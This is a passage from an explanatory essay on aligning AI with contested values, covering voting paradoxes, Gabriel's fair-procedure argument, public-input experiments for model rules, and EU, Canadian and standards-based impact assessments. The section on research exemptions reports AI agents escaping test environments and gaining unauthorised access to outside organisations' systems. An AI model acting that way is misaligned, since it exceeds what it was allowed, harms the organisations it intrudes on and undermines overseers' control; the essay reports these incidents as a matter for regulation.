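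Applicants and auditors prefer explainability to speed, so explainability wins that vote by two to one. Applicants and caseworkers prefer speed to accuracy, so speed wins the next by two to one. Caseworkers and auditors prefer accuracy to explainability, so accuracy wins the third by the same margin. The votes form a cycle even though each group's own ranking is consistent. Whichever value the council picks, two of the three groups prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described this kind of cycle in the eighteenth century.

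A chair who knows the groups' rankings can choose the winner by choosing the order of the votes. If the groups first vote between explainability and speed, explainability wins and then loses to accuracy. If they start with speed and accuracy, explainability is the final winner, and if they start with accuracy and explainability, speed is.

Awarding two points for a first choice and one for a second doesn't help here, because each value gets three points. The council could count people instead of groups, but if it has 1,000 applicants, 30 caseworkers and three auditors, the applicants will win every vote. Someone has to decide how much each group's vote should count, and that decision settles the result.

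In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no cleverer way of combining rankings can avoid the problem entirely. With at least three options and two voters, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking and also meet three mild conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
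- No one person's ranking always decides the result.

Arrow's proof covers rules that use only rankings. If people could also say how much they cared, the council might find that applicants badly want an explanation while the other groups barely mind which value comes second. But then it would have to compare the strength of different people's preferences, and people would have a reason to exaggerate.

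Changing the question can help more than changing the voting rule. Stakeholders can vote on how long the council may take over a decision, rather than on speed versus accuracy in general. Suppose caseworkers want a limit of two days, applicants five and auditors ten, and everyone prefers limits closer to their own. Five days beats two because the auditors side with the applicants, and it beats ten because the caseworkers do. When options lie along one line like this, the middle one always wins. But someone still has to write the question, and people who never apply don't get a vote on any version of it.

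### Gabriel's argument for fair procedures

AI developers face the same difficulty with far more people. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, argues that developers shouldn't try to find the true moral theory and build it into their systems. Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, doubts that any current theory is completely right, since each either has very counterintuitive results in some cases or leaves too much open. Even someone who found the true theory couldn't expect to convince everyone else. Gabriel follows the American philosopher John Rawls here, who thought that reasonable people will go on disagreeing about how to live, however much evidence and argument they share. A developer who built in one moral doctrine would therefore impose it on people who reasonably reject it, which could become a form of domination if the technology is powerful.

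Gabriel concludes that developers should look for a fair way to choose principles that people with different moral beliefs can live under, and he considers three ways of choosing them.

The first is to look for principles that people already share, even if for different reasons. Human rights are his main candidate. Some people support them because they think life is sacred and others because they see them as a contract between citizen and state, and he points to justifications in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. But the most widely accepted rights, such as not to suffer violence, mostly concern what an AI system must not do. Rights to housing or health care would give more guidance, but fewer people accept them.

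The second is Rawls's "veil of ignorance". People imagine choosing principles without knowing who they are or what they believe, so they can't favour themselves. Gabriel thinks they would probably want AI to be safe and, more tentatively, to leave room for human control. They might also want it to benefit the worst-off most. In the housing case, someone who might turn out to be an auditor, a caseworker or a woman hiding from her partner would probably worry most about being the woman, and so would be unlikely to approve a compulsory police check.

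The third approach is to combine people's actual views, by adding up their preferences or through debate and voting. Given Condorcet's and Arrow's results, Gabriel doesn't expect a perfect voting system, but he thinks voting can give principles a legitimacy they would otherwise lack, because people have endorsed them. He wants any process to be fair and inclusive, and to produce lasting principles that give detailed guidance with few gaps. It should also allow for the possibility that nearly everyone is wrong, as people once were about practices that now seem plainly unjust.

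In later work with Geoff Keeling, which Oxford Talks summarises, Gabriel puts more weight on justification. They argue that whoever runs an AI system owes the people it affects reasons that make sense in a society with many different beliefs, and that principles can provide these reasons if they come from a fair process.

Different decisions may also belong to different groups. SCAI's *Values & Norms To Align AI*, from an international conference on AI in Singapore, suggests three levels. The whole world would agree on a few minimum rules, such as which systems nobody may build. Countries, or blocs such as the EU, would add more demanding ones, and individuals and companies would choose the rest. For the council, this means local residents could vote on whether it explains decisions by letter or by phone, but not on whether it follows the country's discrimination law.

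### Replies to Gabriel

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask what justifies the decision procedure itself. Equal votes and open debate rest on moral ideas that some people reject. If those people can't accept the procedure, its result won't be legitimate for them either, and voting on how to vote raises the same problem again. This seems right, but it is less damaging than it sounds, because people who disagree about a great deal can often still agree that a particular procedure is unfair, such as one that lets the software supplier choose the voters.

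Steingrüber and Baum also worry that people with very different values will agree only on principles too weak to regulate anything. Gabriel reports evidence of a similar problem from a review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines. The reviewers found convergence on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but substantial disagreement about what these principles mean and how to apply them. Companies produced the largest share of the guidelines, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were under-represented.

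*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that even people who sincerely agree on principles have to interpret them in each case. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) examines the people and programs that compare a model's possible answers during training. When "be helpful" and "avoid harm" favour different answers, they decide which principle matters more by choosing an answer. A public vote on the two principles would still leave that decision to them.

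A different reply is that developers may not need public approval. Steingrüber and Baum think the strongest case for democratic procedures is that they make coercion legitimate. If an AI shopping assistant refuses to buy meat, the user can go to another assistant or a shop, so Steingrüber and Baum don't count this restriction as coercion unless the assistant has become practically unavoidable. They suggest that keeping several differently aligned systems available could achieve some of what voting is meant to achieve.

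This is a good point about chatbots, but it strengthens the case for public involvement in housing, because a family that can't afford a private flat can't take its application to a rival council with a different scoring system. Competition between chatbots also protects only their users. It doesn't help someone whose neighbour uses a chatbot to write convincing lies about them.

Experts might also be able to justify a choice without claiming to know the true moral theory. One method is to score an action under each theory, multiply each score by the probability that the theory is correct, and add the results. Suppose an expert is 60 per cent confident in a theory on which the police check scores +10, and 40 per cent confident in one on which it scores −30. The total is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−30) = −6, so the council should reject the check. A second expert who gives the theories 80 and 20 per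 cent gets 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = +2 and would accept it. Gabriel objects that people who disagree about morality will also disagree about the probabilities.

Large groups could be better than experts at finding the right answer. If 101 voters judge independently and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time, but this falls to about 2 per cent if each voter's chance is only 40 per cent. Real voters, however, influence each other. The argument also assumes that moral questions have right answers, as Steingrüber and Baum point out, and people disagree about whether they do.

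Equal votes may not be fair. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* starts from Gabriel's view and adds that fairness requires respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength. An applicant who could get hurt has a stronger claim than a caseworker who wants a tidier screen. That is a good reason not to give the three groups in the voting example one vote each, but people will also disagree about how strong each claim is.

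Critics also disagree about whether current training methods could count as fair procedures. According to MINT Research's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that three leading methods don't make a model's answers legitimate on questions where reasonable people disagree. One is constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow a written list of principles. Steingrüber and Baum think this argument confuses making a model follow principles with choosing those principles. Constitutional AI addresses the first problem, and the principles could come from a philosopher or a referendum. A developer therefore can't claim to have consulted the public just because it used human feedback in training.

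Steingrüber and Baum favour a mixture of expert judgement and public participation, with safeguards against any one AI system becoming unavoidable. In the housing case, applicants and caseworkers could list the considerations that matter, and experts could add missing ones, such as disability law. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) is fairly hopeful that people who can't agree on everything can still negotiate to avoid the worst outcomes, or agree to compensate whoever loses.

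### Public input into the rules for AI models

Some developers have tried asking the public. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 Americans helped choose rules for an AI chatbot. According to *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026), participants proposed principles and then voted on some of the candidate principles.

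The experiment used Polis, an online platform that groups people with similar voting patterns and looks for statements that every group supports. It does this, roughly, by multiplying the levels of agreement in the different groups. With two groups of equal size, a statement that 60 per cent of each group accepts scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. A statement that 90 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other accept scores only 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, although the same number of people support it. This scoring protects minorities less strictly than a value dam, because a group can lower a statement's score without vetoing it.

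Anthropic's researchers removed duplicates, combined similar statements and rewrote them as principles. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The researchers trained an experimental model on the public version and found that it showed less social bias than a model trained on the company's version. In 2024 Anthropic added a principle from the experiment, about respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The company decided which of the public's ideas to use in a product, and it used nearly all of them only in the experiment.

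OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how the company's models should behave. In February 2025, OpenAI mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people and said it wanted much broader public input. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, describes a survey of just over 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States and all required to be able to read English. Each participant looked at five to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably want different answers, ranked four possible responses to each and explained their choices. They didn't read the Model Spec.

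OpenAI then had a model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses by applying the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI probably counted pairs of responses, in which case random rankings would agree half the time and 80 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. OpenAI also notes that it had trained the ranking model on human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training and not from the text of the Model Spec. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

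OpenAI researchers read the responses and proposed changes to the Model Spec, rather than combining the rankings into a single public vote. Separately, OpenAI used a reasoning model to look for changes that would bring the model's rankings closer to people's. Staff then reviewed the proposals. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company updated its guidance on political content. It declined or postponed changes that would have allowed erotica and political content tailored to particular audiences.

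Participants never saw the final proposals, so they couldn't correct a misreading of their views. OpenAI acknowledges this and says that such a heavily automated process may not offer enough legitimacy. It also had a plausible reason to keep the final say. Participants considered each prompt separately, and a political message that looks harmless on its own could be dangerous if someone sends a different version to each of a million voters. But a company could cite unseen risks to reject almost anything, so it matters whether outsiders can check its reasons.

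OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that anyone at the company can propose a change to the rules, and that a group drawn from several departments approves the final text. Some rules are hard limits that neither users nor outside developers can override, such as those on help with making a bomb. Others are defaults that people can change, such as tone. OpenAI said in 2025 that public input was less likely to change rules with more authority. The public therefore has the least influence over the hard limits, which also protect people who never use the product, and the most over defaults that users can often change themselves.

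Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. The company said it had asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for feedback while writing it. It didn't report a public sample, a common question or a method for combining the comments, and Anthropic decided what went into the text. Experts can find contradictions and bad arguments that a survey would miss. But people who disagree with the result have less reason to feel that they had a say in it when the company consults chosen experts than when it uses the 2023 procedure.

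### Values from people's own experience

People often say in surveys what they think an AI system should do in general, but they may notice quite different things when they use one. Bell and colleagues compared two sets of written comments. In the first, people who had just compared two responses from a model explained which they preferred. In the second, before talking to any model, people described the principles AI should follow. The table shows how often words related to six themes appeared.

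| Theme | Reasons for preferring a response | General statements about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Getting facts right | 25.1% | 33.1% |
| Directness | 14.2% | 8.3% |
| Tone | 3.6% | 25.5% |
| Safety | 2.5% | 10.7% |
| Ethics | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| Fairness | 0.7% | 11.5% |

Counting words is a crude measure, but the difference in safety and fairness makes sense. Most conversations with a chatbot are harmless, and developers have already trained it not to do many of the things people fear. Someone comparing two explanations of a recipe has no reason to mention discrimination. A developer who learned values only from such comparisons would underestimate the importance of rare but serious harms.

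Developers can also misread a choice between two responses when they don't know the reason for it. In one example, a user wrote that they had "a flurk in my glooben". One response asked the user to rephrase this in English, and the other politely asked what the words meant. The person who chose the second response thought the first was snarky and dismissive, but a developer who saw only the choice might guess that people preferred the second because it was more detailed.

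Bell and colleagues used a language model to turn both kinds of comments into principles, grouped similar ones, and put five from each source into a constitution. Then they compared it with ten principles that an older method had inferred from people's choices alone. Of 51 people who saw both lists, 41 preferred the new one for themselves, and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. But when another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, the two sets scored about the same. The only significant difference was in fairness, where the older method's principles scored slightly higher.

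A constitution built by voting on separate statements can contain ten popular principles and still leave out something important, which people notice only when they see the whole list. Bell and colleagues say that their constitution is only a candidate and that developers should check it with stakeholders before using it. OpenAI could also have checked its final proposals with stakeholders.

In *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026), Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues let users start from their own problems. Twelve researchers who used language models in their work kept diaries of moments when a response didn't fit the situation. Two weeks later they met in small groups for about three hours to discuss what had happened, why it mattered and which values were at stake. The organisers deliberately gave them no list of values.

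Many entries described ordinary failures, such as invented sources or code that didn't work. Others revealed a value that a general survey might not cover. One participant asked about movements against slavery and got mostly American examples. Another, planning a study on a sensitive subject, objected when the model suggested involving people in a mental health crisis. Participants named values such as research integrity, intellectual humility and human care. One group also found a conflict between reliability and sustainability.

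Participants suggested ways for users to deal with conflicts between values while using a model. One was a world map showing which countries an answer draws on, with a compass for changing the focus. Another was a slider for trading off one value against another. Some participants thought the right response was sometimes not to use the model. But nobody built the tools, and Arzberger and colleagues found that several proposals lacked an explanation of how they would work.

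OpenAI's survey of 1,000 people can give a rough idea of how common a view is, at least among people like those who took part. But OpenAI chose the prompts, so participants had little chance to raise other concerns. The diary writers could raise anything that happened to them, but they were 12 academics recruited through the researchers' own networks. Even a random sample of 12 would miss a concern that affects one user in 20 more than half the time (0.95¹² ≈ 0.54). Neither method reaches people who are affected by a model but never use it.

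It would make sense to run the diaries before the survey. The council could ask a dozen applicants and caseworkers to record what goes wrong with the current forms, then ask several hundred people to choose between designs that handle those problems differently. If the designs include a police check, the council should also ask whether it would stop anyone from applying, and let the charity ask women who wouldn't answer the council.

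*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers and concluded that alignment is an ongoing process that includes balancing different groups' conflicting demands. Giving users a slider is one way to continue that process after release, and for an AI research assistant it can remove some conflicts. One historian can ask for more African sources without changing anyone else's answers. Applicants for council housing can't each have their own slider, because a setting that moves one family up the list moves another down. The council has to choose one rule for everybody, and an official residents can hold to account should sign it and publish the reasons.

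## What do laws and standards require, and at what stage?

Developers don't have to use most of the methods described so far. Some governments require part of this work, but usually only when a system is about to be sold or used, after developers have made the main design choices. Standards and official guidance cover earlier stages, but they are mostly voluntary.

The EU AI Act of 2024 is the main binding law. It puts duties on a system's provider, usually the company that develops it, and on its deployer, the organisation that uses it. If the housing council were in the EU, its software supplier would be the provider and the council the deployer. The scoring system would almost certainly count as "high-risk", a category that includes systems public authorities use to decide who gets essential services.

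### Managing risks under Article 9

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout the system's life. The current text of *Article 9*, on the European Commission's website, requires providers to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. They must also evaluate risks from foreseeable misuse and include what they learn after the system goes on sale. They must address risks in the order used in product safety, first through design, then through safeguards, and then through information and training for the deployer.

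Providers have to test against measures and thresholds they set beforehand. The council's supplier therefore couldn't run its tests and then set the threshold at an error rate it had already achieved. It would also have to consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups, which gives it a reason to think about the frightened applicant.

But Article 9 doesn't require the supplier to talk to her, or to anyone else the system could harm. It requires the remaining risk to be acceptable but doesn't define "acceptable". For systems like the council's, the supplier certifies its own compliance. The duty also covers only risks that the supplier can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If the council used the scores to justify dismissing half its caseworkers, the supplier could fairly argue this wasn't its responsibility.

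The supplier keeps the results in technical documents that authorities can demand but the public can't see. A company can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaking any one of most of the Act's rules, according to a guide from Agent Liability EU. Authorities can also order a company to withdraw a system.

### Assessing fundamental rights under Article 27

Article 27 applies to deployers. Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights. They must do this before they first use it. The European Commission's *Article 27* page lists six parts, which the council might complete as follows:

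1. **Describe how the deployer will use the system.** Caseworkers will use the scores to choose whom to offer a flat.
2. **State how long and how often.** Every working day for three years.
3. **List the people and groups affected.** These include applicants, their children and, if the council is thorough, people who never apply.
4. **Identify the specific risks to them, using information from the supplier.** A blank answer about violence could lower the score of a woman in danger.
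5. **Describe human oversight.** A caseworker reads every file in which a key answer is missing.
6. **Plan what to do if the harm happens.** The council names a responsible manager and sets up a way for applicants to complain.

The council sends the completed questionnaire to the national authority that supervises AI products, but it doesn't have to wait for approval. It must update the assessment if something changes. As a public body, it must also publish a summary in an EU database.

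These questions are sensible, but the first assumes that the council will use the system, and none asks whether it should. Article 27 also doesn't require consultation, though the Act's introductory text suggests that deployers could involve representatives of affected groups. ENNHRI (2025), a network of Europe's national human rights institutions, recommends fuller guidance to accompany the questionnaire and suggests a public consultation while the Commission is still writing it. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, argue that AI can affect rights beyond the 23 that the Act identifies.

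The penalty for skipping the assessment is uncertain. Article 27 isn't on the Act's list of duties that carry fines of up to €15 million, so it depends on national law, and each country decides how far it can fine its own public bodies. Anyone with grounds to think the council has broken the Act can complain to the supervising authority, under a right quoted in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, but a woman who never learns that a blank answer lowered her score has no reason to do so.

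National governments may be able to fill some of these gaps. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum, so a country could make its councils consult applicants. But the Act fully harmonises the duties of providers, so the same country couldn't simply add its own risk management steps for them.

### When the EU duties begin

Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July.

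The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive fields such as hiring, education and public services. Article 9 will apply to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Article 27 doesn't cover AI in these products.

High-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin must comply only if their design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A council that started using its scores in November 2027 could wait almost three years before meeting either duty. A company selling hiring software to private employers could keep selling the same design indefinitely without complying. This gives suppliers a reason to release systems before the rules begin and then avoid major changes, including ones that would make the systems safer.

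### The exemption for research

Even after 2027, the Act won't apply to most early work. It excludes AI built and used solely for scientific research. It also excludes research, testing and development on any AI system or model before it goes on the market or into service. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 25* says these exclusions are meant to support innovation and respect freedom of science, and confirms that the second covers work on commercial products.

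Article 9 describes risk management over a system's whole life, but no authority can use it to make the council's supplier consider risks while choosing its training data. A supplier that plans to sell in the EU still has a good reason to start early, because it will eventually need to show that it managed the risks. But it could also write most of the documents just before the sale, when changing the data would cost far more.

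The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, such as a trial in which caseworkers use the scores to make offers. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* points out that the boundary between such testing and laboratory work is often unclear. A test in which the software scores last month's real applications but no caseworker sees the results would presumably be hard to classify. According to Interoperable Europe, an EU website for public administrations, stakeholders have asked for more detailed guidance on the exemptions, especially for medical research.

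Other laws still apply during development. EU data protection law requires an impact assessment before an organisation uses personal data in ways likely to put people's rights at high risk. Training a model on ten years of housing files would very probably qualify. The organisation must also ask the people concerned for their views "where appropriate". The first compulsory assessment of the housing system would therefore come from a privacy law older than the AI Act. Because that law mainly covers personal data, the assessment may not lead the council to consider people who never apply and have no file.

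### Does the exemption cover companies' internal tests?

This question became urgent in 2026 for general-purpose models, which have their own rules under the EU AI Act. Those rules began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could investigate and fine companies only from August 2026 (Tech Policy Press, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

By then, AI agents had escaped from several tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent left its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and how an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies. In October, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026)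 that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

The Commission holds that developers must assess and reduce serious risks from each of their most advanced models "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, also reports that Brussels acknowledged OpenAI had failed to file a required report about another escape in May. If a company must report an escape during testing, at least some of the Act must apply to testing.

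Some lawyers reply that the research exemption covers these tests. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher whom Soares interviewed, describes the Act as product legislation focused on putting things on the market. He sees no clear consensus on how the Commission's powers apply to models still in testing. The European Commission has told the public that research, development and prototyping before the release of a system or model fall outside the Act.

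The Commission probably has the better case when a company already sells the model it is testing, because the Act requires developers of the most advanced models to address risks from development as well as from sale and use. For a model that nobody outside the company can use, the exemption is much harder to dispute, because it covers any testing before release and has no exception for dangerous tests. The rule on real-world testing may not help either, because it concerns temporary trials of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and these companies had meant to keep their agents inside one.

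Even if the Commission wins the argument, its strongest powers are to restrict or withdraw a model, which achieves little if the model isn't on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can also say it has shut down the model and moved to another. He wants regulators to clarify what else they could require, such as cutting off internet access until the company fixes the problem. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the legal powers are sufficient but that the Commission's AI Office needs more money, expertise and political support.

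*EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could begin in December 2026 or be delayed until January.

The Council of Europe's treaty on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, exempts research on systems that aren't yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Whether the exemption covers a test therefore depends on what the test could do to people, which is a better criterion than whether the company has started selling the system. The treaty binds governments rather than companies, so its effect depends on the rules each country adopts.

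### Canada's scored questionnaire

Since 2020, Canadian federal departments that automate all or part of an administrative decision have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before the system goes into use. Official guidance is to complete it at the start of design and again before launch, to check that the answers still describe the system they built.

The form has roughly a hundred questions. Some add to an impact score, for example if the people affected are vulnerable or the effects are hard to reverse. Others add to a mitigation score, for example if the department has tested for bias or consulted groups outside government. The form combines them with a simple rule:

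final score = 0.85 × impact score, if the mitigation score is at least 80 per cent of its maximum

final score = impact score, otherwise

A final score of up to 25 per cent of the maximum puts a system at Level I, up to 50 per cent at Level II, up to 75 per cent at Level III and anything higher at Level IV. Higher levels bring stricter requirements. The software may make the final decision alone at Levels I and II, but a person must make it at Levels III and IV.

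Suppose a federal version of the housing system has an impact score of 58 per cent. With a mitigation score of 79 per cent, its final score stays at 58, which is Level III. If the department reports one more safeguard and reaches 80 per cent, the final score drops to 0.85 × 58 = 49.3, which is Level II. The software could then decide, without a caseworker, who gets a flat, even if the extra safeguard has nothing to do with the risk of a wrong decision.

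Departments publish their results on a government website, where outsiders can check the answers. However, departments can complete the form without speaking to anyone affected, and those that break the rules face measures within government rather than a fine. Local councils and private companies don't have to use the form.

### Standards and guidance that start earlier

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. In its "Map" part, an organisation describes an AI system's purpose and setting, compares its expected benefits and costs, looks for risks in components from other companies, and works out how the system could affect people. The organisation then has enough information to make a first decision on whether to design, develop or deploy the system. Of the procedures described here, Map deals most directly with the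 choice not to build.

ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025, gives guidance on when to carry out an impact assessment, who should approve it and what to record. Companies can't be certified to it, unlike ISO/IEC 42001, a related standard on managing AI that requires impact assessments. ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000 is the international edition of IEEE 7000, the standard linked to Value-based Engineering. Its process begins while the system is still a concept.

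HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's human rights method, starts with an analysis of the AI system's context to judge how much further work is needed. Teams then involve stakeholders, assess the risks and plan how to reduce them, repeating the process as the system changes.

| Instrument | Who acts | When | Must they consult affected people? | Are results public? | If they fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
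| AI Act, Article 9 | Provider | Enforceable from sale or first use | No | No | Fine or withdrawal |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies and some companies | Before first use | No | A summary, for public bodies | National penalties |
| Canada's assessment | Federal departments | Before launch; advised at start of design | Not to complete the form | Yes | Measures within government |
| NIST "Map" | Any organisation | Before design | Advised | Organisation decides | No penalty |
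| ISO/IEC 42005 | Any organisation | Organisation decides | Advised | Organisation decides | No direct penalty |
| ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000 | Any organisation | Concept stage | Yes, or their representatives, to claim conformity | Organisation decides | Can't claim conformity |
| HUDERIA | Governments and organisations that adopt it | Planning stage | Advised, in proportion to risk | Adopter decides | No penalty unless national law adds one |

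### What the timing leaves uncovered

None of the binding duties in the table requires a company to examine its objective before design starts. If the council begins its Article 27 assessment a month before launch, it may find that the scores predict past caseworkers' decisions instead of need. By then the supplier has trained the model and the council has probably paid for much of it. The council can avoid this by doing a first assessment before it chooses a supplier and writing the results into the contract, which Article 27 permits but doesn't require.

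Articles 9 and 27 also don't cover harm during development, such as psychological injury to data labellers. Article 9 concerns risks the system itself poses, and Article 27 concerns harm from its use. Employment law may protect the labellers.

These duties may not apply at all to research that never becomes a product. A laboratory can publish a better method for tracking people from the air without selling anything, and the companies that later use it may be in countries with no such law. The AI Act also excludes systems built exclusively for military purposes, so it wouldn't have applied to a tool made only for Project Maven.

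### The case for human rights due diligence

Building on rules that companies already know is one way to cover more of these cases. The 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights ask companies to look for ways they could harm people's rights, prevent or repair the harm, and report on what they did. Companies should start as early as possible in a new activity and also examine harms linked to their suppliers, which would include harms to the labellers. The principles apply even if a company has no product on the market.

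*Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI rules should use these principles instead of inventing new methods. Under the principles, the severity of a harm depends on how many people it affects, how grave it is and whether anyone can put it right. A bank or hospital may already use these criteria, so it could discuss risks with an AI company without learning new terms. The paper criticizes the AI Act and NIST's framework for not referring to the principles, which makes companies more likely to end up with several slightly different assessments.

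They also think general duties to find and address risks will last longer than rules about particular technologies. They give the example of the AI Act, which lawmakers drafted before the main developments in generative AI.

The argument is sensible, but the evidence for it is mostly professional experience. Allison-Hope and colleagues chose their ten insights by asking what advice experts keep repeating, and four of the five contributors worked at Google at the time. Advice can be popular among consultants without preventing much harm. HUDERIA uses very similar criteria for severity, which at least suggests that they are practical for AI. But the principles are voluntary, and a company that assesses itself can decide that the harms it causes are minor.

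### Do mandatory forms become box-ticking?

A legal requirement makes companies do the assessment when they would otherwise skip it, but they may do only enough to complete the form. Article 27 doesn't apply yet, so nobody can say how carefully deployers will follow it, but its text makes a careless assessment fairly easy. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier assessment or on one from the supplier. Since the July amendments, it may also copy relevant parts of its data protection assessment or refer to them. The Commission must provide a questionnaire with an automated tool, and it lists guidelines with a template among the guidance it is preparing.

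Each of these measures saves work, and making a council describe the same database twice achieves little. But ten councils that buy the same software could all submit the supplier's answers without any of them speaking to an applicant.

Experience elsewhere shows that people can meet a requirement with little thought. Many NeurIPS authors put little time into their compulsory impact statements. Canada's scoring rule rewards a department for reaching 80 per cent, whether or not the last safeguard it adds addresses its most serious risk. These cases don't show how often this happens.

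*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) notes that most methods for evaluating AI lack evidence that they are usable or effective. It proposes that outsiders interview the people involved and examine both how an organisation built its AI system and what the system does. In trials on a company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, the method identified problems specific to each. Two trials by the method's designers are only early evidence, but interviews, unlike forms, allow follow-up questions when an answer is vague.

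Even a poor form can be useful later, because under the amended AI Act, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents through the supervising authority. An equality body investigating the council could then compare the council's promises with what happened to applicants. This works best if the form requires specific answers. The council could tick yes to "Did you consult affected groups?" after a single call to a tenants' association. It would find "Which groups did you consult, what did they object to, and what did you change?" much harder to answer without having spoken to anyone.

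## Does early analysis change what gets built?

A company can answer every question on an impact form and still build what it had planned. Researchers studying whether early analysis changes products have mostly asked developers whom they consult and why, or examined projects that organisations dropped. They have rarely compared similar projects with and without the analysis, so they know much more about how companies work than about what effect the analysis has.

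### Whom companies consult

The most detailed evidence on company practice comes from *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*. Kallina and colleagues began with 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including UNESCO, the OECD and Amnesty International, but excluded companies' own guidance. Twenty-six of the organisations recommend involving stakeholders to give affected people some power over decisions, and 22 recommend it to help developers anticipate risks. The researchers then surveyed 130 people who work on AI systems and interviewed ten of them.

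Most respondents gave reasons that would apply to any software product. Fifty-eight per cent wanted to understand stakeholders' needs, 48 per cent to make the system easier to use, and 41 per cent to match customers' expectations. Only 11 per cent wanted to give affected people a say. Kallina and colleagues treat the most common reasons as commercial. This may be slightly unfair, because 52 per cent also wanted to understand stakeholders' concerns, which can include concerns about harm. But the interviews support their reading, as nine of the ten interviewees talked about meeting the needs of clients or the market.

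Of the 130 respondents, 28 per cent said their system affected the public, but only 4 per cent involved the public. For affected non-users, the figures were 32 and 11 per cent. The counts below, calculated from other percentages in the study, show whether the developers who expected to affect a group were the ones who involved it. The figures above can't show this because they are shares of all respondents.

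| Group | Respondents who expected to affect it | Of these, how many involved it | Other respondents who involved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical users | 97 | 60 (62%) | 15 of 33 (45%) |
| Affected non-users | 42 | 6 (14%) | 8 of 88 (9%) |
| The public | 37 | 3 (8%) | 2 of 93 (2%) |

None of the differences between the last two columns was statistically significant, and Kallina and colleagues conclude that involvement doesn't depend on whether a system affects people. The test is too weak to support that conclusion, because a real difference would be hard to detect with only five cases of public involvement in total. Respondents who expected to affect the public were in fact almost four times as likely to involve it. The data better support the conclusion that involvement was rare, since 34 of the 37 respondents who expected to affect the public didn't involve it.

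The sample has other limits. Ninety-nine respondents came from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. It had no filter for AI practitioners, so the researchers relied on screening questions. About 84 per cent lived in Europe, 82 per cent were men, and 78 per cent had worked on AI for three years or less. A junior engineer may not know whom the managers consulted before the project began. Kallina and colleagues think the topic attracted people who already favour involving stakeholders, so ordinary practice may be worse. That is plausible for the ten interviewees, who volunteered for a long conversation, but less so for people who took a paid survey.

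### Why consultation changes so little

Managers usually choose the objective before anyone talks to outsiders. None of the ten interviewees described setting objectives jointly with users or affected non-users. Nearly all said the objective came from their own management or a customer's, and only three used consultation to check whether it was worth pursuing. In the housing case, applicants might first hear about the system after the council had decided to score them.

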